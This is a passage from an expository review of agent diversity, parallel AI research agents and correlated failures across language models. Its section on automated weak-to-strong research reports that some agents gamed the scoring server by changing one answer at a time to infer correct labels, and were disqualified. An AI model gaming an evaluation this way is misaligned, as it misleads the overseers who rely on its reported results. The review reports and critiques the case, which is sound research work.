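πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (target SND / current SND) × dᵢ(o)

where o is the observation, dᵢ is the agent's own deviation from the shared policy, and current SND is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. Suppose that the shared policy gives a force of 2 and two agents have deviations of 0.5 and −0.5, so their actions are 1 apart. With a target of 3, DiCo triples the deviations. The agents then apply forces of 3.5 and 0.5, which are 3 apart. In practice, Bettini and colleagues estimate the current SND from recent training data and update it gradually.

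One of their tasks, Dispersion, closely resembles the door example. Four agents start at the same point and have to collect four pieces of food around them. With a target of 0, the agents moved as a group from one piece to the next. With no target, they spread out, but two of them sometimes chased the same piece. With a target of 6, each went straight to a different piece, and the team learned faster.

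In a game of tag, two agents chased a third. Without an SND target, the chasers reached an SND of about 0.3 and both simply ran after the third agent. A target of 0.6 almost doubled their reward, and they learned new tactics, such as one chaser driving the third agent into a corner while the other blocked its escape. This is good evidence that the search without a target had missed a better strategy, because the task and the reward were the same in both cases.

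DiCo can also force agents to differ where it does not help. When two agents had to reach the same goal, they did best with a diversity target of zero. With small positive targets, they differed mostly far from the goal, where it did less harm. With a target of 1, only one reached the goal. A high SND therefore doesn't mean a team has covered more useful options. The main limitation, as Bettini and colleagues acknowledge, is that a designer has to know roughly how much diversity a task needs or train several teams to find out.

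### When agents should act alike

Sharing a network does little harm if the same actions are best for every agent. Bettini and colleagues placed four agents inside a large package that they had to push to a goal. Teams with an SND of 0 or 0.1 learned fastest, because all four had to push in the same direction. In Tessera and colleagues' game with identical actions, the shared network scored perfectly with 16 agents, while separate networks almost always failed.

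Sharing can also work when agents need different actions, as long as they have different observations. Fu and colleagues compared shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft maps, where each unit makes decisions based on its own surroundings. Even without agent numbers, the shared network won more often on seven of the maps. On one map it won 92% of the time, compared with 13% for separate networks. Adding agent numbers raised the shared network's win rate on nine of the ten maps, so Fu and colleagues recommend always including them and suggest trying separate networks only for small teams.

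Making agents explore more may not solve the problems that sharing a network causes. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cooperation collapsed in teams with a shared network as exploration increased. The result concerns deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action, and may not apply to other learning methods. Still, it casts doubt on the common assumption that sharing is harmless.

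Recent methods try to find the right amount of sharing during training. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that repeatedly measures how much the agents differ and regroups them, so that only similar agents share a network. Tessera and colleagues use one shared network to generate separate weights for each agent from a code that identifies the agent. This separates the effect of an agent's identity from that of its observations, which reduces the conflict between updates.

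Across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, Tessera and colleagues' method was competitive with six alternatives. It matched separate networks on Dispersion and ordinary shared networks on StarCraft-like battles that reward uniform behaviour. It generally beat DiCo on navigation tasks, partly because Tessera and colleagues struggled to find a good diversity target for DiCo in teams of more than two agents. The method's main drawback is that a network that generates other networks' weights can need many more parameters.

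The identifying codes also changed with the task. Tessera and colleagues started four agents with unrelated codes, an average distance of 1 apart. The distance fell to 0.88 after the agents trained towards a single goal, but stayed at about 1.01 when they trained towards four different goals. The fall is small, but it suggests that the method can make agents more alike when the task requires it, without a designer setting how similar they should be.

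## AI researchers working in parallel, and the ideas they propose

AI research agents propose methods, write the code to test them and use the results to decide what to try next. Nobody can list every possible method beforehand and assign one to each agent, as a designer could with the four doors. How widely a team searches therefore depends largely on which methods its agents propose.

### Nine agents on one research problem

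In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which makes mistakes. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

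The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak labels has a PGR of 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

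Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment but could read the others' findings on a shared forum and download their code. A separate server scored the agents' predictions without showing the agents the correct labels. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weight of each training example. In the undirected team, all nine received the same prompt.

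The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the undirected team scored almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69.

Wen and colleagues tracked the variety of ideas by having Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and combining several models. At each step, they calculated the entropy of the families that the active agents were working on. With nine agents, the entropy is 3.17 bits if each works in a different family, but 1.45 bits if six work on self-training and the other three work in three other families. The undirected team's entropy soon fell sharply as its agents concentrated on a few families,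 especially self-training, while the directed team's agents stayed spread out.

This is weak evidence that the spread caused the higher score, because there was only one team of each kind. The agents read each other's findings, so they do not count as nine independent tests. Wen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling agents within a team, so the intervals do not measure how much a second team would have differed. The starting directions may also have raised the score by pointing the agents to good methods. Giving one of these directions to all nine agents would help separate this effect from the effect of the spread.

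The undirected agents may have converged because they shared a prior or because they read the same forum. An observation from earlier development runs points to the prior. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, the pool was also heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Agents using this pool made much less progress than agents with vague directions, partly because many reasonable-sounding ideas failed in practice.

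The score of 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic reports that it disqualified entries when it caught agents gaming the setup. Both teams could submit freely, so this problem casts more doubt on the score than on the difference between the teams.

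The methods also transferred unevenly. The best reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on the production system.

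Even so, the agents tried some ideas that people might not have, and succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One such method, which Wen and colleagues call alien, kept the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar texts. It reached a PGR of 0.75.

### Starting points that soon converged

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested different starting points with more teams. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train faults out of small language models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A method's score measures what share of the gap between the untrained model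 and a perfect result the method closes, combined over several tests.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues used these ideas to compare three kinds of team: one with no human idea, one in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and one in which each agent started from a different one. They ran each kind of team seven times and sorted the agents' proposals into eight families of methods.

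Teams given five different ideas searched more widely at first. Their entropy over eleven neighbouring proposals was 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for teams with one shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, close to the 0.44 bits that result when ten of eleven proposals belong to one family. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, although the differences were within the margin of error.

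Seven runs of each kind are better evidence than one, but the result does not refute the April experiment. The August agents started from detailed methods, not vague directions, and were allowed to abandon them if something else worked better. They also worked on a different problem, read a shared literature survey and could see a leaderboard of all results. Different starting points may help only if something stops the agents from converging afterwards. The web-search threads in DivInit did not converge after different first queries, but they could not see each other's results.

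Sharing results may still be worth the loss of variety. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, its score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But they ran each version only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than 6.2 points.

The proposals converged even more on some faults. For sycophancy, 98% of them used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, however, the agents switched to another training method about halfway through, once it performed better. These categories of training method are broad, so two proposals in the same category can use very different data.

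Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the search did not correlate with its success, because variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. But they tracked the best score so far, which cannot fall, so it would rise over a run whether or not variety helped. They also note that the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which they call the exploratory phase. Variety was only slightly higher then, though, and most searches make their largest gains early. Neither observation shows how much a wider search would have found.

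The study compares the novelty of human and AI ideas, but not their spread. Three Claude models rated how far each idea was from earlier work and how surprising it would be to a researcher, both on a scale from 1 to 100. Human ideas averaged 45 for distance and 42 for surprise, compared with 37 and 33 for a random sample of the agents' ideas. Thirty copies of one very unusual idea would score highly on both measures but cover only one region.

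In at least one case, people and agents ended up in the same region. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method differed mainly in the details. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own answers as the target. The overlap may come from a shared literature more than from anything specific to AI, since both adapted the same earlier training method.

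The best AI method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven faults. The comparison favored the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, it shows that an AI team can search narrowly and beat untested human ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tried to push the agents away from their usual proposals. In two further runs, the agents could train a method only if a Claude model rated it above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Some of this increase was guaranteed because the filter selected for the same kind of rating, but it shows that the agents could produce proposals they would not normally have tried.

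The filter's effect on performance was mixed. The score for sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, though this may be chance because scores varied so much between repeated runs. The score for power seeking stayed at 41%. In a separate test, another model held difficult conversations with the trained model. The unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one in this test, but the unusual method for sycophancy was worse.

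### What happens when the first ideas are more alike

An experiment that changed the agents' first ideas gives more direct evidence that variety can help. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, analysed about 11,000 attempts at machine-learning competitions. These came from MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the competition site Kaggle, such as classifying images or detecting toxic comments. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that score well enough to win a medal.

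An agent starts each task with up to five ideas, then debugs and improves them. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the variety of these first ideas as the entropy of the model architectures the agent planned to use. Variety depended on the software that controls the language model. With OpenAI's o3 and software called AIDE, two architectures made up 70% of the first ideas. With o3 and different software, called AIRA, it took four architectures to reach 68%. The language model's prior was the same in both cases, so the instructions and the design of the search must explain the difference.

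Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. Agents built on the three stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different architectures in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for those built on the three weaker ones. This correlation does not show that variety helps, since a stronger model might both propose more architectures and write better code.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed the variety of the agent's ideas while keeping the language model, DeepSeek R1, the same. The standard agent could see its earlier ideas, and its instructions asked for different approaches and for ideas that went from simple to complex. For the low-variety version, they removed those two instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. They ran both versions ten times on 22 competitions, with two search methods. The standard agents used at most two architectures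 in their first ideas on 40% of the competitions, and the low-variety agents did so on 70%.

The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and by 8.4 with the other. About half of this fall came from two competitions in which the agent had to convert text such as numbers and dates into spoken words. The low-variety agents kept trying to use T5, a language model from Google, and kept running out of time. The standard agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches that worked.

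Across all 22 competitions, the share of attempts with a valid submission fell from 98% to 92% with one search method and to 90% with the other. If two competitions, 9.1% of the total, accounted for the whole fall, their share fell by about 66 percentage points with the first method and 88 with the second.

Variety therefore helped partly by protecting against approaches the agent could not carry out. Suppose each approach to a task has a 60% chance of being one the agent can get to work. If all five first ideas use the same approach, the agent fails 40% of the time. If they use five different approaches, and these succeed or fail independently, it fails about 1% of the time. Variety helps here even if every approach would produce an equally good result if it worked.

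This benefit should shrink as agents get better at writing code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that variety will matter more in the future for finding good approaches, but their experiment cannot test this. DeepSeek R1 is also several generations old. The remaining half of the fall in the medal rate, roughly 3.5 to 4 points, came from the other 20 competitions and could have several causes.

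Besides changing variety, the intervention removed the standard instruction to make the first idea simple. Simple ideas are more likely to work and finish in time, so removing the instruction could lower the medal rate even if the ideas stayed equally varied. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may have side effects. The experiment lowered variety below its usual level, so it does not show that raising it above that level would help. Changing the temperature had no effect on the medal rate.

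Agents can also settle on an approach too early in longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes pilot runs in which agents often explored too little before committing to one. The researchers then barred the agents from writing their paper during the first 48 hours, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. They still found that agents committed too quickly to unpromising approaches, which is unsurprising because extra time does not by itself change what an agent is likely to propose.

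### How agents' ideas compare with human papers

The experiments so far concern machine learning, where an agent can test an idea within hours. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied ideas from 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology, but did not test whether the ideas worked. They generated 219,655 ideas using five language models and five frameworks for organising the work, such as having a model criticise its own idea or having several agents discuss it. GPT-5.4 produced about 1% of the ideas, and four much smaller models produced the rest.

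For each idea, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers, called seed papers. In four of the frameworks, it could also search for other papers available at the time. All the frameworks asked for novel ideas. To reduce the effect of writing style, Tang and Yang then had a language model extract the research question and method from every idea and human paper, and turned the results into embeddings.

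They used the human-written seed papers as the comparison for the spread of ideas within a research area. For the other three measures, they used follow-on papers, which are later human-written papers that cite at least one seed paper.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
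| Share of the next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score of the most similar papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were more similar to each other than the human papers were in every field except mathematics, and they stayed closer to the seed papers in all 12 fields. They also covered fewer of the keywords that became most common in the field the following year, and they resembled papers with fewer citations.

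Tang and Yang give examples of ideas that stayed close to the seed papers. The five seed papers were about networks of linked items, and their methods included random walks, which follow links at random, and a technique based on polynomials. One language model produced an idea with each of the five frameworks. Four of the five ideas used random walks, and four used polynomials. Their names included PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN.

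Moving further from the seeds did not necessarily make the ideas more varied, as the results for each framework show:

| Source | Distance between ideas | Distance from seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single request to a model | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

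Agent Laboratory, in which two agents play a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student, came closest to matching the human papers' distance from the seed papers, but its ideas were the most alike. This is probably because its agents are instructed to specify the machine-learning models and datasets to use, whatever the field. If every idea about offshore wind power becomes a machine-learning project, the ideas become less like the seed papers but more like each other.

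Using different language models added only a little variety. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the 0.599 for human papers.

### Missed regions or ordinary incremental science

A small distance from existing papers does not show that the agents missed anything important. Most research extends earlier work, and a small change to a known method can be worth more than an unusual idea that fails. The comparison with follow-on papers is meant to allow for this, because those papers also build on the seeds, but it probably favours the human papers. The agents had to start from all five seeds, while a follow-on paper has to cite only one and may do so for a minor reason, such as using the same dataset. Part of the difference in distance could therefore come from how Tang and Yang chose the papers.

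The human papers are also finished work. The researchers had months to run experiments, change direction and drop ideas that failed, while the agents had no feedback from experiments. A fairer comparison would use human proposals written from the same five abstracts, or AI papers written after months of experiments.

The citation measure is the weakest of the four. Tang and Yang could not count citations for unpublished ideas, so they used the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers. On human papers, this average had a correlation of 0.166 with a paper's own score, so it explained less than 3% of the variation. They describe the AI result as 21.3% lower than the human one, but this percentage is misleading because the score is based on logarithms. Assuming natural logarithms, the gap of 0.105 corresponds to about 10% fewer citations. GPT-5.4's ideas scored about the same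 as the human papers, although they resembled one another more than any other model's ideas did.

The keyword measure comes closer to measuring coverage, because it checks the ideas against a list that does not depend on the agents. Human papers covered 36.5% of the list and AI ideas 28.5%, so at least 8% of the keywords, on average, appeared in the human papers but in none of the AI ideas, which is direct evidence of a gap. However, the human papers also missed most of the list. The list contains only the most common topics of the following year, so a good idea that nobody else was working on would not raise an agent's score.

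Tang and Yang also checked whether each idea's research question and method were new, meaning absent from the five seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. An idea that applies a new method to an old question can be in a new region, so this result does not show that the agents stayed in one region. But a method absent from five papers may still be common elsewhere. Tang and Yang do not report the same percentages for follow-on human papers, so it is unclear whether people ask new questions more often.

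A better test would start with older seed papers and list the different approaches that researchers later took, and which ones succeeded. Language models trained only on text from before those approaches would then propose ideas from the same papers, and the score would be the number of successful approaches proposed at least once. This would measure how well the models cover the regions known to matter, but it would still leave out good approaches that neither people nor agents have tried.

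## Models from different developers that give the same answers

In Tang and Yang's study of research ideas, using several language models instead of one added only a little variety. The models may still have different weaknesses, so a mixed team could find solutions that copies of one model would all miss. Software engineers once hoped the same of programs written by separate people, and an experiment published in 1986 tested this.

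### Separate programs with the same faults

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

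Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, about ten times the roughly 127 such tests expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of these tests, eight programs failed.

In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent shared faults. One fault was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do when the angle between two of the points, seen from the third, is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one of their programs to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, all of them among the 231.

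Failures can coincide even without shared teaching. Eckhardt and Lee showed that they do so more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small program and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

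*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the task with AI agents that used models from several developers, and found a similar pattern. Many of the programs, including ones from different agents and in different programming languages, made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05, but a circle with a radius of 1 is large enough. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed exactly the same tests.

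Majority voting helped mainly against unusual faults. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a voting group of three failed 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 tests and which two better programs could outvote. Voting does not help when two of the three programs make the same mistake. About a third of the possible groups still failed at least once.

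### How much a mixed group gains

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of mixing models directly. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding solutions that failed basic tests, Nogueira and colleagues formed groups of three or five, let them vote on each output, and calculated

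effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members)

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures were independent. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 on average. Effectiveness was 0.44 when the five solutions came from at least two models and 0.24 when they all came from one, so mixing models achieved almost twice as much of the possible gain, but still less than half of it.

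The groups from one model were nevertheless more reliable, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is probably because strong models had more solutions left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. A developer who adds weaker models to a strong one may make failures more independent but get a worse result.

How often two models fail the same tests also depends on which models are paired. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each pair's shared failures were above the number expected if the models failed independently. The average was 2.04, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to which tests their programs failed.

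### Open-ended questions and the river of time

A contest problem has one correct output for each input, which limits how much good programs can differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto. They took 100 of these from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They then measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

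When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models also used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

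Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that a two-dimensional plot captured at most 41% of the variation in the embeddings. They therefore had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. They did the same with 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them:

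| Time is compared to | Original study's answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because an answer may contain several metaphors. Five of the newer models often listed several, which accounts for much of the extra variety. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

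The answers therefore form one dominant group with many rare alternatives. They are even more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the rare answers show that the models can already produce other metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to elicit these by changing the request, for example by asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would say. Across 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The new wording seems to have spread the answers more evenly without clearly adding new ideas.

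Schaeffer and colleagues also question what a similarity of 0.8 means. Answers to different requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same request are more similar because they share a topic and usually a format. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore no higher than the similarity between answers that express different ideas.

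Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. However, that test measured repetition within single models, so it does not show how much of the excess is common to models from different developers.

Jiang and colleagues also did not collect answers from people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the time example cannot show that models are unusually alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that supports this broader claim. Wenger and Kenett compared answers on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

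### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Wrong answers can reveal more than right ones, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Kim and colleagues used two large collections of multiple-choice results and looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. This is how often the two chose the same wrong option:

| Collection | Models | Average agreement | Agreement if choosing at random |
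|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

More accurate models agreed more often. For HELM, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree 60% of the time, rising to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

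Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong options on a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the models that get it wrong. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked among the three at random. People would probably also agree more often than chance on such a question.

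Faulty questions can also create agreement. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. This affects accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and all models answer them correctly. Two weak models both fail 300 other questions and choose the same wrong option on half of them, so they agree on 170 of their 320 shared apparent errors, or 53%. Two strong models both fail 60 other questions and also agree on half, so they agree on 50 of 80, or 62.5%. The strong models appear more alike, although both pairs agree on half of their shared real mistakes.

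*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with over 12,000 questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. On seven questions, 36 or all 37 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked as wrong. Six of those seven questions had either an error in the key or more than one correct option.

Faulty questions are unlikely to explain most of the agreement. Half of the model pairs in Bradley's data shared at least 4,592 errors, and every pair agreed more often than random choice predicts. Bradley regards the faulty questions as exceptional, but he describes checks only for the most extreme cases, so they could still explain part of the rise in agreement among accurate models.

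Kim and colleagues also tested models on a task without an answer key. They had 20 models rate job applicants' résumés, then simulated companies hiring for the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but any suitable ones would be joint misses that using several models did not prevent.

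In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright and colleagues break models' responses into separate claims, group claims with the same meaning, and measure their variety with the exponential of the Shannon entropy. They found that variety has generally increased over time, although larger models produce less of it than smaller ones. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings, because a newer model can make more varied claims in open-ended answers and still choose the same wrong option as its competitors on a test.

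Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways when writing code, which is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' results. But Kim and colleagues take questions that both models fail and check whether the wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues check whether two programs fail the same tests. Strong models could fail together less often and still tend to make the same mistake when they do. The tasks also differ, so it is unclear whether greater accuracy makes models' weaknesses more alike in general.

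### Where the similarity could come from

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, so the models learn from many of the same explanations, clichés and mistakes. Some developers also use synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated, which can pass that model's patterns to the new one. Preference training may also push different models towards the same familiar answers through the typicality bias described earlier.

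Each of these causes would have a different effect. If web text is responsible, models from different developers should already give similar answers before any further training. If preference training is responsible, their answers should become more alike during it. If synthetic data is responsible, a model should become more like the model whose text it learned from. A good experiment would vary one cause and hold the others fixed, but few people outside the companies know what their models were trained on. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible explanations and leave the causes to future research.

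Most of the evidence is indirect. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, a shared architecture raised agreement on errors by about eight percentage points and a shared company by about seven. Related models are therefore more alike, but we can't tell from these figures which part of their common history makes them so.

In the HELM data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Two Meta models, one based on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models, but with agreement this high, an undisclosed connection seems more likely than coincidence. Public information about how models are related may therefore be incomplete.

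In Bradley's comparison, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model further trained to follow instructions, made errors unlike those of any other model. Its base model, Llama-3-70B, did not stand out in this way, and neither did the next version of the instruction-following model. The further training may have changed which wrong answers the model gave, though a fault in how it was tested could have had the same effect.

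The task itself may also lead models to give the same wrong answers. Both Knight and Leveson's students and the AI coding agents had trouble comparing angles with limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, while *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* attributes it to an ambiguous specification. A model with completely different training could still misread an ambiguous specification. But the agents may also have learned from code written by people who made such mistakes, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of the task from that of training.

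### Do models represent the world in the same way?

A deeper explanation is that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve. A representation is the list of numbers that a network calculates for an input such as a sentence or a picture. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that representations converge because networks all learn to describe the same reality, even if their data and design differ.

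It makes no sense to compare these lists number by number, because the first number in one network has no particular connection to the first in another. Researchers can instead compare which inputs each network places close together. They give both networks the same n inputs and find the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for input i, the similarity is

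average over all i of (number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

If the networks share six of ten neighbours for every input, the similarity is 0.6. If the neighbours were random, the expected similarity would be k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

As with the time metaphors, a similarity far above chance can have a simple explanation, such as both networks grouping texts by topic. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are 20 texts on each of 50 topics, and two networks group them by topic but otherwise arrange them at random. In each network, a text's ten nearest neighbours then come from the 19 other texts on its topic, so the expected similarity is 10/19, or 0.53, even though the networks share only the grouping by topic. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of inputs and on k.

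According to Kim and colleagues, two studies from 2025 found similarities between models. Jha and colleagues showed that embeddings from one model can be translated into those of another, and Wolfram and Schein found consistent activity at similar depths in several networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that these similarities could explain why models make the same errors. This is plausible, but neither result shows whether the models with the most similar representations also share the most errors.

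Models with similar representations can still make different proposals. A language model turns its representation into a probability for each possible next word, and two models can do this differently. Both might place rivers close to tides and far from thieves, yet one might compare time to a river in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%. They would then need different numbers of samples to produce a comparison with a thief. Instructions also change a model's proposals without changing its weights, as happened when Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors. Conversely, two models with very different representations could both have learned that "time is a river" is the safest answer.

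### Predicting shared failures from how models write

It would be useful to predict which models fail together before testing them on the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this by compressing the models' answers, much as a computer makes a zip file. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

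distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

If the texts take up 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The distance reflects phrasing and formatting as well as shared ideas. It also depends on how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou recalculated it with the bytes shuffled and removed the part predictable from the shuffled texts.

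They applied the measure to 38 models' answers to open-ended requests. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks. Because some wrong options are tempting, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question.

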